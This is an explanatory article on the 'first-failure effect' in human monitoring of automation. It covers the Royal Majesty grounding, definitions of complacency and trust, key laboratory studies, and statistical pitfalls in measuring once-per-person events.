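# First-failure effects after long runs of reliable automation

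## What is the first-failure effect?

The first-failure effect is the claim that an operator whose automated system has worked without fault for a long time will detect its first error less often, or handle it worse, than later errors. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have looked for the effect in laboratory monitoring tasks, flight simulators, simulated control rooms and self-driving cars. Reviewers have called the evidence equivocal. The disagreement is partly about data, but a good part of it arises because authors use the name for more than one thing and because some experiments cited in support of the effect compared something else.

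The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty in June 1995 illustrates this kind of event. About 52 minutes after the ship left St. George's, Bermuda, for Boston, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, calculating the ship's position from heading and speed without a satellite fix to correct for wind and current. The autopilot kept steering by those positions because its programmers had not made it detect the change of mode. As a safeguard, the autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning estimate and would sound a loud alarm if that estimate differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Because the receiver was now dead reckoning too, the two estimates agreed and the alarm did not sound.

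A northeast wind blew for about 34 hours. According to *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, in the trade magazine Professional Mariner, the officer on the Royal Majesty's last evening watch told investigators that he relied on the GPS position, thought of Loran (an older radio navigation system) as a backup, and did not routinely check one against the other. A buoy that should have marked the ship's route never came into view, but the master was told twice that it had. The ship then ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket. It was carrying 1,509 people and was about 17 miles from where the officers thought they were, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*. Nobody died, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

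These officers kept watch as if the receiver had never failed them. But we can't learn much about first failures from an accident, because nobody can rerun the voyage with a crew that had already seen such a fault, or with one that plotted every position by hand. Those comparisons require experiments, and describing the experiments requires some terms.

### The terms

The *first failure* is the first error an automated system makes while a particular operator is using it, whether or not the operator notices. An operator who misses the first failure has still had it, and the second failure will be the first one they know about.

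*Reliability* is the share of cases that the automation handles correctly. A warning system that judges 98 situations out of 100 correctly is 98 per cent reliable, but this figure doesn't distinguish between types of error. In an *automation miss*, the system stays silent or does nothing when it should have acted. In a false alarm, it warns of something that isn't there. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) points out that people respond differently to these errors, so two systems with the same reliability can produce quite different behaviour in their users. The automation can also give *wrong advice*, which is an incorrect recommendation. Following it is a *commission error*.

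A *silent failure* is one that the system does not announce. It can be gradual. Tan and colleagues describe automation whose reliability declines with no outward sign, so the operator has to infer the change from scattered small errors while continuing the task. How much a silent failure matters depends greatly on how much time it leaves to respond. The officers of the Royal Majesty had more than a day, while a driver may have seconds. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020), a driving-simulator study, graded failures by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing.

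*Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants, and so missing failures or detecting them late. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), which presents a questionnaire for measuring people's tendency towards complacency, finds that most definitions agree on three elements: a person monitors an automated system, the person checks it less often than some proper rate, and performance suffers. The second element is hard to establish because researchers must work out the proper rate. They have often skipped that step and used a missed failure or a very slow response as the measure of complacency. But an operator can look straight at the right gauge and fail to take in what it shows, and researchers who record only the miss will mistake this for neglect. The evidence of neglect is better than usual for the Royal Majesty because the officer described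 his own habits.

Complacency is easy to confuse with *trust*, which is an attitude. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, and most later writers use this definition. Researchers usually measure trust with ratings. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, observes that agreement on the definition is fairly robust, but that there are many dozens of tools for measuring trust. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as leaving the automation in charge or following its output without checking. Trust and reliance often go together, but a nurse may distrust an infusion pump and rely on it anyway because there are six other patients, while a pilot may trust the autopilot completely and still check it every minute because the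 airline's procedures require it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that people may also rely on a diagnostic aid whose reliability is below roughly 75 per cent, the point at which it stops being worth using, even when they would do better to ignore it.

*Trust inertia* is the tendency of an operator's trust to change more slowly than the automation's performance. *Expectancy* is how likely the operator thinks a failure is at a given moment and place. An operator can have low expectancy without high trust. For example, a driver may be sure that the car's steering system will fail some day but not expect it to fail on this bend.

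The *degree of automation* is how much of a task the automation does. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) breaks the task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, recommending a decision and carrying out the action. The degree rises as the automation takes on later stages or more responsibility within each stage. A display that highlights two aircraft on converging paths has a low degree of automation, while a system that turns one of them away has a high degree. When such a system fails, the operator takes the task back, which researchers call a *return to manual control* or, in cars, a *takeover*.

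### Three comparisons under one name

Suppose people in an experiment caught only 40 per cent of automation failures. Whether that is a first-failure effect depends on what the figure is compared with, and researchers have used at least three different comparisons.

Some experiments compare how many faults two groups catch. One group watches an automated system for faults it fails to deal with, and the other does the whole job by hand. Other experiments give each person a single failure, early in the session for some and late for others. A few give each person several failures and compare the first with those that follow.

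The table shows how these comparisons can come apart. All the numbers in it are invented.

| What the person has to catch | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults, working by hand | 80% | 80% |
| A lone automation failure, early in the session | 60% | 40% |
| A lone automation failure, late in the session | 40% | 40% |
| The first of several automation failures | 40% | 40% |
| The second | 40% | 70% |
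| The third | 40% | 75% |

In Laboratory A, automation halves the detection rate, and a long faultless run before a single failure lowers it further. But people there miss the second and third failures as often as the first, so there is no first-failure effect. An experiment there with only one failure per person would not reveal this. Laboratory B does have the effect, with detection rising from 40 to 70 per cent after people experience one failure. The timing of a single failure makes no difference there.

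Comparing automation with manual work cannot by itself show a first-failure effect. People may catch fewer faults with automation simply because watching a process is different from running it, and that would apply to the tenth failure as much as to the first. There is some evidence for this. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment that varied the automation's reliability. People detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even when it failed often, so that they had already met many failures, they did worse than people working by hand.

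A plainer problem with the early-against-late comparison is that both conditions contain a first failure. If people do worse in the late condition, the cause may be the longer faultless run or an hour of tedium. Either way, the comparison doesn't show how the same people would handle a second failure. Later papers cite the best-known experiment of this type, by Molloy and Parasuraman in 1996, as evidence for the first-failure effect, although its participants watched for a single automation failure.

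Only a comparison of the first failure with later ones tests for a first-failure effect in the literal sense, because the other comparisons include no later failure. This comparison has its own difficulties, since later failures also come later in the session, when the operator has had more practice.

### The name and its two senses

The term goes back to a 1999 technical report by Merlo, Wickens and Yeh on displays that direct the user's attention to targets. Wickens developed the idea further in a literature review for the US Army. In *Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention*, Wickens and Xu (2002) concluded that the reliability of automation is only weakly related to how much it helps when it works and how much harm it does when it fails. They therefore distinguished the harm observed at the first failure from the harm at later ones.

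Authors have used "first-failure effect" in two senses. In one, people detect the first failure poorly and improve afterwards. In the other, which authors trace to Wickens and Xu, the first failure reduces trust and reliance more than later failures do.

A single process could produce both the loss of trust and the better detection of later failures. The operator misses the first failure, learns of it, loses trust, relies less on the automation, checks it more, and so catches the next failure. But any of these steps can fail to happen. An operator who never learns of the first failure has no reason to change anything. One who loses trust may have no time to check more. Detection may also improve while trust stays high, because the operator now knows what a failure looks like on the screen.

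The two senses also need different measurements, because the effect is a difference between levels in the detection sense and between drops in the trust sense. If a trust rating falls from 9 out of 10 to 5 after the first failure and then to 4 after the second, the first drop is four times the second. Part of that difference may arise only because there was less trust left to lose by the second failure.

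The timing of failures complicates the study of trust, as it does the study of detection. *How Can I Trust You* (2025), a study of drivers, reports conflicting results from earlier research outside driving. One experiment found that late failures damage trust more than early ones, and another found the reverse. The proposed explanation is a difference in method. The experiment that found late failures more damaging measured trust with a questionnaire after the session, when a late failure would also have been fresher in people's minds. Comparing early and late failures does not show whether a first failure reduces trust more than a second.

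### What counts as a failure

Counting first failures requires a definition of "failure". Hardware faults and software errors are the clear cases. Automation used outside its design limits is a less clear case, and the least clear is automation that works as its designers intended but surprises the user.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, began a debate by arguing that researchers define "automation failure" either too narrowly or too broadly to test predictions about how people respond to it. Cooke (2024), in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, explains that the narrow definition includes only a failure of the support system itself, while the broad one includes any misconception a person has about the automation. Skraaning and Jamieson proposed three categories between these extremes. Elementary failures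 are isolated faults in the automation. Systemic failures arise from the interplay of equipment, logic and functions. The third category covers breakdowns between the automation and the people using it. Slips by people and organisations fall outside all three categories.

MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX meant to push the aircraft's nose down near a stall, shows why the systemic category is useful. According to *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024), the software originally acted when the measured angle between wing and airflow passed a threshold, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. It then trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds, and did so again for as long as those conditions held. On the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines flights that crashed, a faulty sensor gave a high angle from the start, while the aircraft accelerated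 and climbed normally. The software followed its rules on false data, so under the narrow definition it did not fail.

Fifteen commentaries responded to the article, taking different positions. Chiou doubts that the field needs a classification to make progress, and worries that a label such as "automation failure" leads people to blame the technology rather than the organisation that neglected to test it. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, would rather ask how the display conveys what the automation is doing, both when it fails and when it works as designed but an accident still happens. The most relevant point for first failures comes from van Paassen and colleagues, who argue that operators care about what the automation does for them and see any loss of that support as a failure, wherever the fault lies.

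Which event counts as a person's first failure depends on the definition. For example, a pilot's autopilot might have worked correctly last year but changed mode when the pilot didn't expect it, and its computer might break down today. Today's breakdown is the first failure under a narrow definition that counts only malfunctions, but the second under a broad one that also counts correct behavior that surprises the pilot. Even under the narrow definition, the pilot's expectations may have already changed last year.

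Operators also do not always classify events the way an experimenter would. Cooke describes an experiment with a simulated three-member drone crew in which a confederate posed as an autonomous agent and deliberately made comprehension errors. When part of the crew's display failed in other trials, the two real crew members worked around it by passing each other the missing information. When the supposed agent made errors, they repeated their requests, and often they gave up and moved on to the next target. Some concluded that the mistakes must be their own, because they thought an artificial intelligence ought to know the task better than a newcomer.

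## How did laboratory studies first show that people miss a lone automation failure?

The first experiments avoided disputes about what counts as a failure by using very simple automation. A computer had one job, such as warning of aircraft at the same altitude or correcting an engine fault, and the experimenters chose in advance when it would fail to do it. Four studies published between 1989 and 2007 took this approach. The first found little harm, but its participants had almost nothing to do except watch the screen. The later studies gave people more work, then cut the failures to one, and then made the automation more reliable and had people use it for longer.

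### An aid that missed two conflicts

In the 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration planned to give air traffic controllers a computer that would alert them to possible conflicts between aircraft. Its planners knew the computer would miss some conflicts and expected controllers to catch those themselves. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) tested whether people with a computer to help them could still catch the conflicts it missed.

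Forty paid university students with no training in air traffic control watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, each with a label giving its identity, altitude and speed. The students had to look for two kinds of event. In the easy kind, three Xs replaced the altitude on a label, which meant that the aircraft's altitude transponder had failed. In the hard kind, two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude, which a student could discover only by comparing labels. The student then had to work out whether the two aircraft were likely to meet and, if so, have the computer propose a new altitude for one of them. An event that a student didn't notice ended after 90 seconds.

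Half the students worked without help, while the other half saw a message in the corner of the screen whenever the computer detected two aircraft at the same altitude. Thackray and Touchstone programmed the computer to miss two of these conflicts, one about midway through the first half-hour and one in the last 10 to 15 minutes. They told the aided students that the computer would probably miss a few conflicts and that catching these was an important part of the job. The unaided students saw the same traffic, so the researchers could compare how the two groups handled the missed conflicts.

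The aided students fell furthest behind near the start. Thackray and Touchstone had expected this to happen towards the end, because they thought the students would depend more and more on the computer.

| | Early conflict | Late conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find it, aided | 28.2 seconds | 26.0 seconds |
| Average time to find it, unaided | 14.1 seconds | 23.9 seconds |
| Students who found it, aided | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
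| Students who found it, unaided | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Everyone found the early conflict, but the aided students took twice as long on average as the unaided students, with some aided students taking far longer than the rest. For the late conflict, the difference in speed was small and not statistically significant, and almost as many unaided students as aided ones missed it.

The aided students were barely faster at the second failure than at the first. The aid slowed people down only at its first failure, which looks a little like a first-failure effect, but the gap between the groups closed mainly because the unaided students had slowed by almost ten seconds. All the aided students found the first failure and five never found the second, which is the reverse of what the first-failure effect predicts.

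The first failure may have taught the aided students to search harder, making up for their growing tiredness. They may also have been slow at the start because they lacked practice, since the computer had been finding same-altitude pairs for them while the unaided students had been finding their own. To separate these explanations, Thackray and Touchstone would have needed a third group whose computer failed only near the end, because all their aided students had already had one failure by then.

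The faultless run before the first failure was also very short. The first half-hour contained only six same-altitude events, so the computer gave at most five correct alerts before it missed one. It then gave at least 14 more before its second miss, about an hour and a half after the first. If a long faultless run makes people careless, the effect should have been clearer at the second failure.

Thackray and Touchstone thought their instructions might explain why it didn't. The aided students knew the computer would miss things, saw themselves as its backup, and may have worked harder as a result, but both groups rated their effort and attentiveness similarly. The researchers warned against applying the result beyond fairly short periods of monitoring, and suggested long field studies with rare failures.

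The students never missed the three Xs and found them about as quickly at the end of the two hours as at the beginning, so they were evidently still scanning the screen. But the unaided students' average time to find two aircraft at the same altitude rose from 19.8 seconds in the first hour to 30.4 in the second. Thackray and Touchstone concluded that a long watch mainly harms the detection of events that take some thought to recognise. This helps to explain the later results.

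### Giving people other work

The students in the air traffic experiment could give the radar screen their whole attention, but a pilot has to divide attention between flying the aircraft and watching the engine gauges. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reproduced these competing demands with a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer.

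Their simulation, the Multiple Task Battery, descends from software that Comstock and Arnegard (1992) developed so that people without pilot training could do tasks like an aircrew's. The original, described in *The multi-attribute task battery for human operator workload and strategic behavior research*, also included radio messages and a window showing upcoming work. Experimenters could assign a task to the participant or the computer, and the software recorded performance on each task separately.

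Parasuraman and colleagues used three of the tasks:

1. In the tracking task, the participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting marker near the centre of a window. The marker wanders off whenever the participant stops correcting it.
2. In the fuel task, the participant turns pumps on and off to keep the main tanks near a set level while the engines burn fuel. There are many ways to do this, and the levels need regular attention but not constant attention.
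3. In the engine-monitoring task, pointers move up and down on a set of gauges. A malfunction sends a pointer out of its normal range. The automation is supposed to detect this and correct it, and the participant has to respond if it doesn't.

People do the first two tasks by hand, which keeps them busy. They don't have to do anything for the third as long as the automation works. When the automation misses a malfunction, the only sign is a pointer in the wrong place.

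Forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions. For some, the automation detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For the others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. The constant-reliability group caught 33 per cent of the malfunctions that the automation missed, while the variable-reliability group caught 82 per cent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

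In a second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues removed the other tasks. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the malfunctions that the automation missed, regardless of how reliable the automation was or whether its reliability varied. So hard-to-read gauges can't explain the poor detection in the first experiment. The result also helps explain why the aid did not reduce accuracy in the air traffic experiment, where the students had a single screen to watch.

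High reliability alone can't explain why constant reliability should be worse than variable reliability, because the constant condition included automation that performed poorly throughout. One plausible explanation is that people form an impression of how good the automation is, set their checking to match, and revise it only when something changes. Automation that switches between low and high reliability every ten minutes completes one period of each in twenty minutes. In their 1997 review of research on the use and misuse of automation, Parasuraman and Riley listed consistency, reliability and workload among the factors that affect how well people monitor.

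This experiment does not show a first-failure effect, although researchers often cite it as the first demonstration of complacency and its abstract makes the same claim. The automation failed many times for each person, and the figures of 33 and 82 per cent are averages over all those failures. The difference between the groups also took about 20 minutes to appear, by which time the automation had already failed to deal with some malfunctions. If anything, the experiment shows that people can keep missing failures after several have occurred.

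Another objection was that the automation was much less reliable than real cockpit equipment. Even at its more reliable setting, it missed about 12 per cent of malfunctions. Airlines would not keep an engine monitor with that record for long, and a crew who had to fly with it would soon learn to ignore it. People might treat more reliable equipment differently. They might check it even less, because it so rarely gave them a reason to, or they might notice a failure more easily because it was so surprising. An experiment in which the automation fails every few minutes can't show which is right, and it also gives participants far more practice at spotting failures than any pilot would get.

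### One failure for each person

Molloy and Parasuraman addressed this objection in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) by letting the automation fail only once. One of three groups did the tracking, fuel and engine-monitoring tasks together. Another monitored the same engine gauges and had no other task. The third did a simple visual vigilance task, watching a plain display for a rare signal. The failure came either in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session or in the last ten.

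People doing all three tasks were worse at detecting the single automation failure than at detecting engine malfunctions when they monitored the engines without automation. This answered the complaint about the 12 per cent failure rate, because people missed failures even when the automation failed only once.

A weakness of this comparison is that participants have several malfunctions to catch under manual control but only one under automation. People look for common events more readily than rare ones, with or without automation, so part of the difference may come from the rarity of the failure. Separate experiments have tested whether low expectation can account for the misses.

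Molloy and Parasuraman also found that, among people doing all three tasks, more detected the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The same was true of the simple vigilance task. But people who monitored only the engine gauges did equally well in both periods.

No single cause easily explains that pattern. People who had only the gauges saw the automation work faultlessly for the same 20 minutes, but they didn't decline, as they should have if people miss late failures because they have grown confident in the automation. People did decline in the simple vigilance task, which gave them hardly anything to do, so having too much to do doesn't easily explain the late misses either.

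There may have been two causes. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people who watch for rare signals on a dull display detect fewer of them as time passes. This *vigilance decrement* could explain the result on the simple task. In the full simulation, people may have gradually shifted some of their attention from the gauges, which rarely went wrong, to the tracking and fuel tasks, which visibly went wrong when neglected. When people monitored only the gauges, the task may have been demanding enough to hold their interest, and they had nothing else to attend to. This is a guess that fits the three results, and Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment did not test it separately.

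The air traffic experiment gives another reason to be careful when interpreting the late failures. Four of Thackray and Touchstone's 20 unaided students missed the late conflict, though all of them had found the early one. Complacency about automation can't explain those misses. Some of the decline over a session therefore happens without automation, and researchers need a group working by hand for the same length of time to measure it.

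Molloy and Parasuraman's early and late failures were both first failures, whatever caused the decline. Their result suggests that busy people find a first failure harder to catch after a longer wait, but it doesn't show how they would have handled a second.

Thackray and Touchstone gave each aided student two failures, but the second came so late that any benefit from experiencing the first can't be separated from the effect of 90 more minutes of work. Testing the first-failure effect with Molloy and Parasuraman's materials would require comparing two groups at the same point late in the session, one that had already had a failure and one that hadn't. The comparison would need many people, because a single failure yields only one hit or miss per person.

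### Longer experience and higher reliability

Participants in these experiments had less than a day's experience with the automation, and thirty minutes is little compared with the experience of someone who has used an autopilot for years and seen it work thousands of times. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) partly addressed this limitation in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*. They ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures, using automation whose reliability was closer to that of real equipment. They also tested whether people would detect a single automation failure over three sessions.

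At these realistic levels of reliability, people monitored very poorly, and they got worse as they gained experience with the system. This is the clearest evidence in the four studies that a longer history of good performance by the automation goes with worse checking. People usually get better at a task they repeat, and these participants presumably got better at flying the simulated aircraft, but they became less likely to notice when something else went wrong.

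The decline may have had causes other than too much trust in the system. People may have become bored over the three sessions, or they may have learned, correctly, that failures were very rare and that looking for them seldom turned one up. An experimenter could distinguish boredom from the effect of the automation's reliability by giving another group the same number of sessions with less reliable automation. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), the doctoral dissertation that reports two studies of the same design, specifically describes the continuing decline with experience as affecting the monitoring of highly reliable systems. That favours reliability as the explanation, though boredom may also set in sooner when nothing ever goes wrong.

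People also did worse on displays that required more mental work, and Bailey counted this among the most important influences on their performance. On the demanding displays, performance also kept falling as experience grew. This agrees with what Thackray and Touchstone had seen almost 20 years earlier, when their students kept finding the three Xs but became slower at finding two matching altitudes. Designers can address this fairly directly by making failures easier to recognise, whereas telling people to be more vigilant would not reduce the thought needed to recognise them.

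Bailey and Scerbo also asked people how much they trusted the automation. In both studies, people trusted the automation more when it was more reliable, and monitored it less well. Bailey reports that people who said they had more trust and confidence in automation, and used it more often, monitored less well overall. This seems to support the common-sense view that people miss failures because they trust the machine.

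The support is weaker than it first appears because the automation's reliability can influence both trust and monitoring. The two can therefore be correlated even if neither affects the other. Suppose one group uses automation that almost never fails and another uses automation that fails often. The first group will report higher trust because its automation is more reliable. It will also catch a smaller share of failures, perhaps because it has had less practice at recognising them. When the two groups are combined, people with higher trust will have missed a larger share of failures, even if trusting and sceptical people within each group did equally well.

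Missing a failure can also lead people to trust the automation more. A person who doesn't notice the failure believes the automation has worked perfectly and will rate it accordingly if asked afterwards, while a person who caught the failure may give a lower rating. The data would then show high trust alongside poor monitoring, even though the poor monitoring came first. To show that trust leads to misses, researchers need to measure trust before the failure, among people using equally reliable automation.

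### Students and scripted failures

The four studies agree more than their main results suggest. Thackray and Touchstone found no loss of accuracy from automation, while the three later studies all found poor monitoring when people also had something to do by hand. When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the other tasks, detection was nearly perfect, and when Molloy and Parasuraman did the same, detection no longer declined over the session. So there is good evidence that people who are busy with other work often miss a failure of automation they are supposed to be watching, including one that happens only once. There is almost no evidence that they miss the first failure more than later ones, because the only one of the four studies that clearly separated a first failure from a second found more misses at the second.

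It is harder to know how far these findings apply outside the laboratory. The participants were students with little training and nothing at stake. In the air traffic experiment, a conflict that a student missed disappeared after a minute and a half. In the Multiple Task Battery, a person who neglects the joystick sees the marker drift off at once, but a person who neglects the gauges may never find out, so someone who wants to do well could sensibly concentrate on the joystick. The misses were real, but a pilot who thinks a missed engine fault could kill everyone on board has a reason to check the gauges that the students lacked. However, Thackray and Touchstone reported that students in their laboratory generally took the work seriously and often seemed to see themselves as real controllers.

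The automation was artificial too, in a way that may matter more. The computer in the air traffic experiment missed two conflicts because the experimenters had picked them from a list, not because they were hard to detect. Different students got different pairs, so that the peculiarities of one pair would not affect the results. This was good experimental practice, but it meant that a student could not learn where the computer was weak. Real automation tends to fail for reasons. For example, a conflict detector that depends on reported altitudes will be useless for an aircraft whose transponder has stopped reporting its altitude, and an experienced controller would know to watch that aircraft. The students had no such knowledge, so they could guard against a failure only by checking everything all the time.

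## How can an event that happens once per person be measured?

An experimenter measuring how fast people react to a light can show each person the light 200 times and average the results. Each person can give only one result for a first failure, a catch or a miss, because any later failure is no longer the first. Wickens (2001), in *Attention to safety and the psychology of surprise*, complained that most psychological research on attention analyses typical or average behaviour, although accidents often begin with a surprising event. Researchers do this partly because average behaviour is much easier to measure.

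### What twenty people per group can show

Suppose 20 people experience the first failure of their automation, and another 20 experience a failure after several earlier ones. Ten people in the first group (50 per cent) and 16 in the second (80 per cent) catch the failure. Groups of this size are common, and a gap of 30 percentage points looks large.

A 95 per cent confidence interval is the range of true detection rates that fit the data reasonably well. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, puts this range at about 30 to 70 per cent for the first group and 58 to 92 per cent for the second. So the first group's true rate could be anywhere from poor to fairly good.

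Fisher's exact test gives a p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two groups were equally good at catching failures. Here it is about 0.10, and researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is 0.05 or less. If one more person in the second group had caught the failure, the p-value would have been 0.04. The ordinary chi-squared test, which relies on an approximation that is rough in small samples, gives 0.047 for the original counts. Whether this experiment shows a statistically significant first-failure effect therefore depends on one person's response or on the researchers' choice of test.

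If the true rates are 50 and 80 per cent, an experiment with 20 people per group will reach significance on Fisher's test only about 41 per cent of the time. This chance is called the study's *power*. Raising it to the customary 80 per cent takes about 39 people per group by the standard formula, or about 45 with the correction for Fisher's test. Smaller effects require many more people, with about 170 per group needed to tell 50 per cent from 65 per cent. A small study that finds no difference between first and later failures is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

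Psychologists who study *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice something plainly visible while attending to something else, have the same problem and have sometimes solved it by testing thousands of people. For one experiment in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, the researchers recruited people online until at least 2,200 had failed to notice an unexpected shape. Of the 10,830 participants, 2,339 missed it. With that many people, the 95 per cent interval around the share who missed it extends less than one percentage point either way, but researchers cannot put that many airline pilots through a simulator.

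Testing more people gives a more precise estimate of the group's detection rate but reveals little about any individual. If half of a group catches the first failure, each person may have had an even chance, or half may have been certain to catch it and the other half certain to miss it. One observation per person cannot distinguish between these possibilities. This also weakens studies that try to predict who will miss a failure from a questionnaire about trust, because chance can affect whether a person catches it, however careful they are.

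### Why the second failure is a poor comparison

It seems more efficient to expose each person to several failures and compare the first with the rest. Each person then acts as their own control, so differences between people matter less.

When experimenters test each person under two conditions, they normally put half the people through one order and half through the other. They can vary the order of the faults this way, so that the easier one doesn't always come first, but they can't give anyone a second failure before a first. By the second failure, people have had more practice at the task, which should help them, and are more tired, which should hurt them. They may also know what a failure looks like. The difference between the two detection rates combines these effects, which can cancel out, as they may have done in Thackray and Touchstone's air traffic experiment.

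Researchers who only want to know whether people detect later failures better can count knowing what a failure looks like as part of the effect, but those testing whether trust causes the misses have to remove its influence.

People who missed the first failure without learning of it also make any improvement look smaller. Suppose 40 per cent of people catch the first failure, and catching it raises their chance of catching the next from 40 to 80 per cent. The people who missed the first still have a 40 per cent chance. Overall, 56 per cent will catch the second failure, so a 40-point gain among those who learned appears as a 16-point gain in the group.

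Analysing people who caught the first failure separately from those who missed it creates a new error. Suppose nobody learns anything, and half the participants are attentive and catch any failure with a probability of 80 per cent, while the other half are inattentive and catch it with a probability of 20 per cent. Of those who caught the first failure, 68 per cent will catch the second, compared with 32 per cent of those who missed it. Catching the first failure seems to have taught people to watch more closely, but the difference arises only because more of the people who caught it were already attentive.

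Researchers who compare first and second failures in the same people should report how many people improved and how many got worse, as well as the totals, because the same totals can produce different p-values. For example, 10 of 20 people might catch the first failure and 16 the second. If six people improved and nobody got worse, the exact test for paired results gives a p-value of 0.03. If eight improved and two got worse, the p-value is 0.11.

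### Detection times for people who never respond

Detection time seems to give more information than a record of whether a person noticed the failure, since noticing after five seconds is better than noticing after fifty. But people who never notice have no detection time.

Suppose a fault stays on the screen for 60 seconds. Six people out of ten notice it, after 8, 12, 15, 19, 30 and 50 seconds, and four never do. The average for those who noticed is about 22 seconds. In another group of ten, only three people notice, after 8, 12 and 15 seconds. Their average is about 12 seconds, so the second group appears almost twice as fast even though more of its members missed the fault. Entering 60 seconds for everyone who missed the fault is better but still wrong, because the experimenter knows only that those people would have needed more than 60 seconds.

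Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. The true value is unknown, but part of the information about it survives. *Estimating Dynamic Signals From Trial Data With Censored Values* gives responses cut off by a time limit as a common example in behavioural research. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, keeps censored observations in the calculation. For each period, the researcher counts the people who have not yet noticed the fault and works out what share of them notice it during that period. This share is the *hazard*. The first group of ten gives these figures:

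| Time since the fault appeared | Had not yet noticed it | Noticed it in this period | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 seconds | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 20 to 40 seconds | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 40 to 60 seconds | 5 | 1 | 20% |

Multiplying the shares of people who did not notice in each period (60, 83 and 80 per cent) gives 40 per cent still unaware after a minute, which matches the four people who missed the fault. The median detection time is 30 seconds, since half the group had noticed by then. If the simulator had crashed 25 seconds into one person's trial, the calculation would include that person among those who could still notice until the crash, but not afterwards.

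The hazards also show when people are likely to notice the fault. In this example, a person who hasn't noticed it in the first 20 seconds becomes less likely to notice it soon, which the average conceals. *Analyzing Response Times and Other Types of Time-to-Event Data* (Panis, Schmidt and colleagues, 2020) recommends this kind of analysis, called event history analysis, for response times in general.

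Survival analysis works properly only when the cut-off is unrelated to how close the person was to noticing. A fixed limit of 60 seconds meets this condition, but a crash may not. Speeding drivers reach the obstacle sooner, and if they are also less attentive, the trials that end early are those of the people who would have taken longest to notice.

The cut-off also determines what counts as a miss. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, used a computer model of where pilots look and counted an event as missed if the simulated eye did not reach it within 7.5 seconds. They admitted that their only firm basis for this figure was that it fitted earlier data best. If one laboratory allows 10 seconds and another allows 90, their miss rates aren't comparable.

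### Participants who expect something to happen

A volunteer in a study of a warning system can guess that the system will fail at some point, because the study would otherwise have little purpose. A pilot on a routine flight has no such reason for suspicion. Detection rates from experiments may therefore be too high, and the gap between first and later failures too small.

Inattentional blindness researchers hide the purpose of the experiment behind a dull task. In *The Commingled Division of Visual Attention*, people counted spots through seven practice trials and seven real ones. On the eighth real trial, a shape appeared with the spots, and participants then answered a question about whether they had seen anything else. After that question, everyone knew to look for extra shapes, so each person could provide only one useful observation. The experiment had 45 participants and three levels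 of difficulty, which gave 15 useful observations per level.

Another precaution is to ask people afterwards whether they had expected something and to exclude those who had. In one experiment in *Loads of unconscious processing*, the researchers excluded two of 114 people because they had anticipated the unexpected object or knew what the study was about. The researchers couldn't reliably predict how many people they would have to exclude, so they kept recruiting until enough remained. In studies of automation failures, this precaution can bias the results, because someone who has just caught a failure may believe they saw it coming even if they hadn't. Excluding such people removes more of those who caught the failure than of those who missed it, which makes the measured detection rate too low.

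It may be possible to surprise the same person more than once. *Using virtual reality to induce multi-trial inattentional blindness* reports an experiment in which people saw similar displays many times and were repeatedly asked what they had seen. On average, they still reported no experience of the stimulus on 91.5 per cent of trials. When they later attended to the stimuli, they saw them clearly on 97.5 per cent of trials. The method may not carry over to automation failures, because the participants had no reason to care about what they missed, whereas an operator who learns that the automation has let a fault through has a strong reason to look for the next one.

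### Testing with off-nominal events

*Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing* (Foyle and Hooey, 2003) describes how to test new cockpit equipment with *off-nominal* events, which range from small deviations from normal operation to complete breakdowns. Foyle and Hooey had met some test designers who wanted to leave such events out, or save them for the last trial, because they feared contaminating the data on normal use. Other designers, who were testing alerting systems, put an alert in every trial, or in about 90 per cent of them, to avoid wasting simulator time.

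In the second kind of test, participants expect an alert whenever they sit down, unlike in real use. Foyle and Hooey recommend making 80 to 90 per cent of trials entirely normal, so that participants come to expect the system to work and use it as they normally would instead of looking for faults. The normal trials also provide a baseline for each pilot's steering. If a pilot was steering as well as usual just before the event, the researcher can rule out the explanation that the pilot had stopped doing the task.

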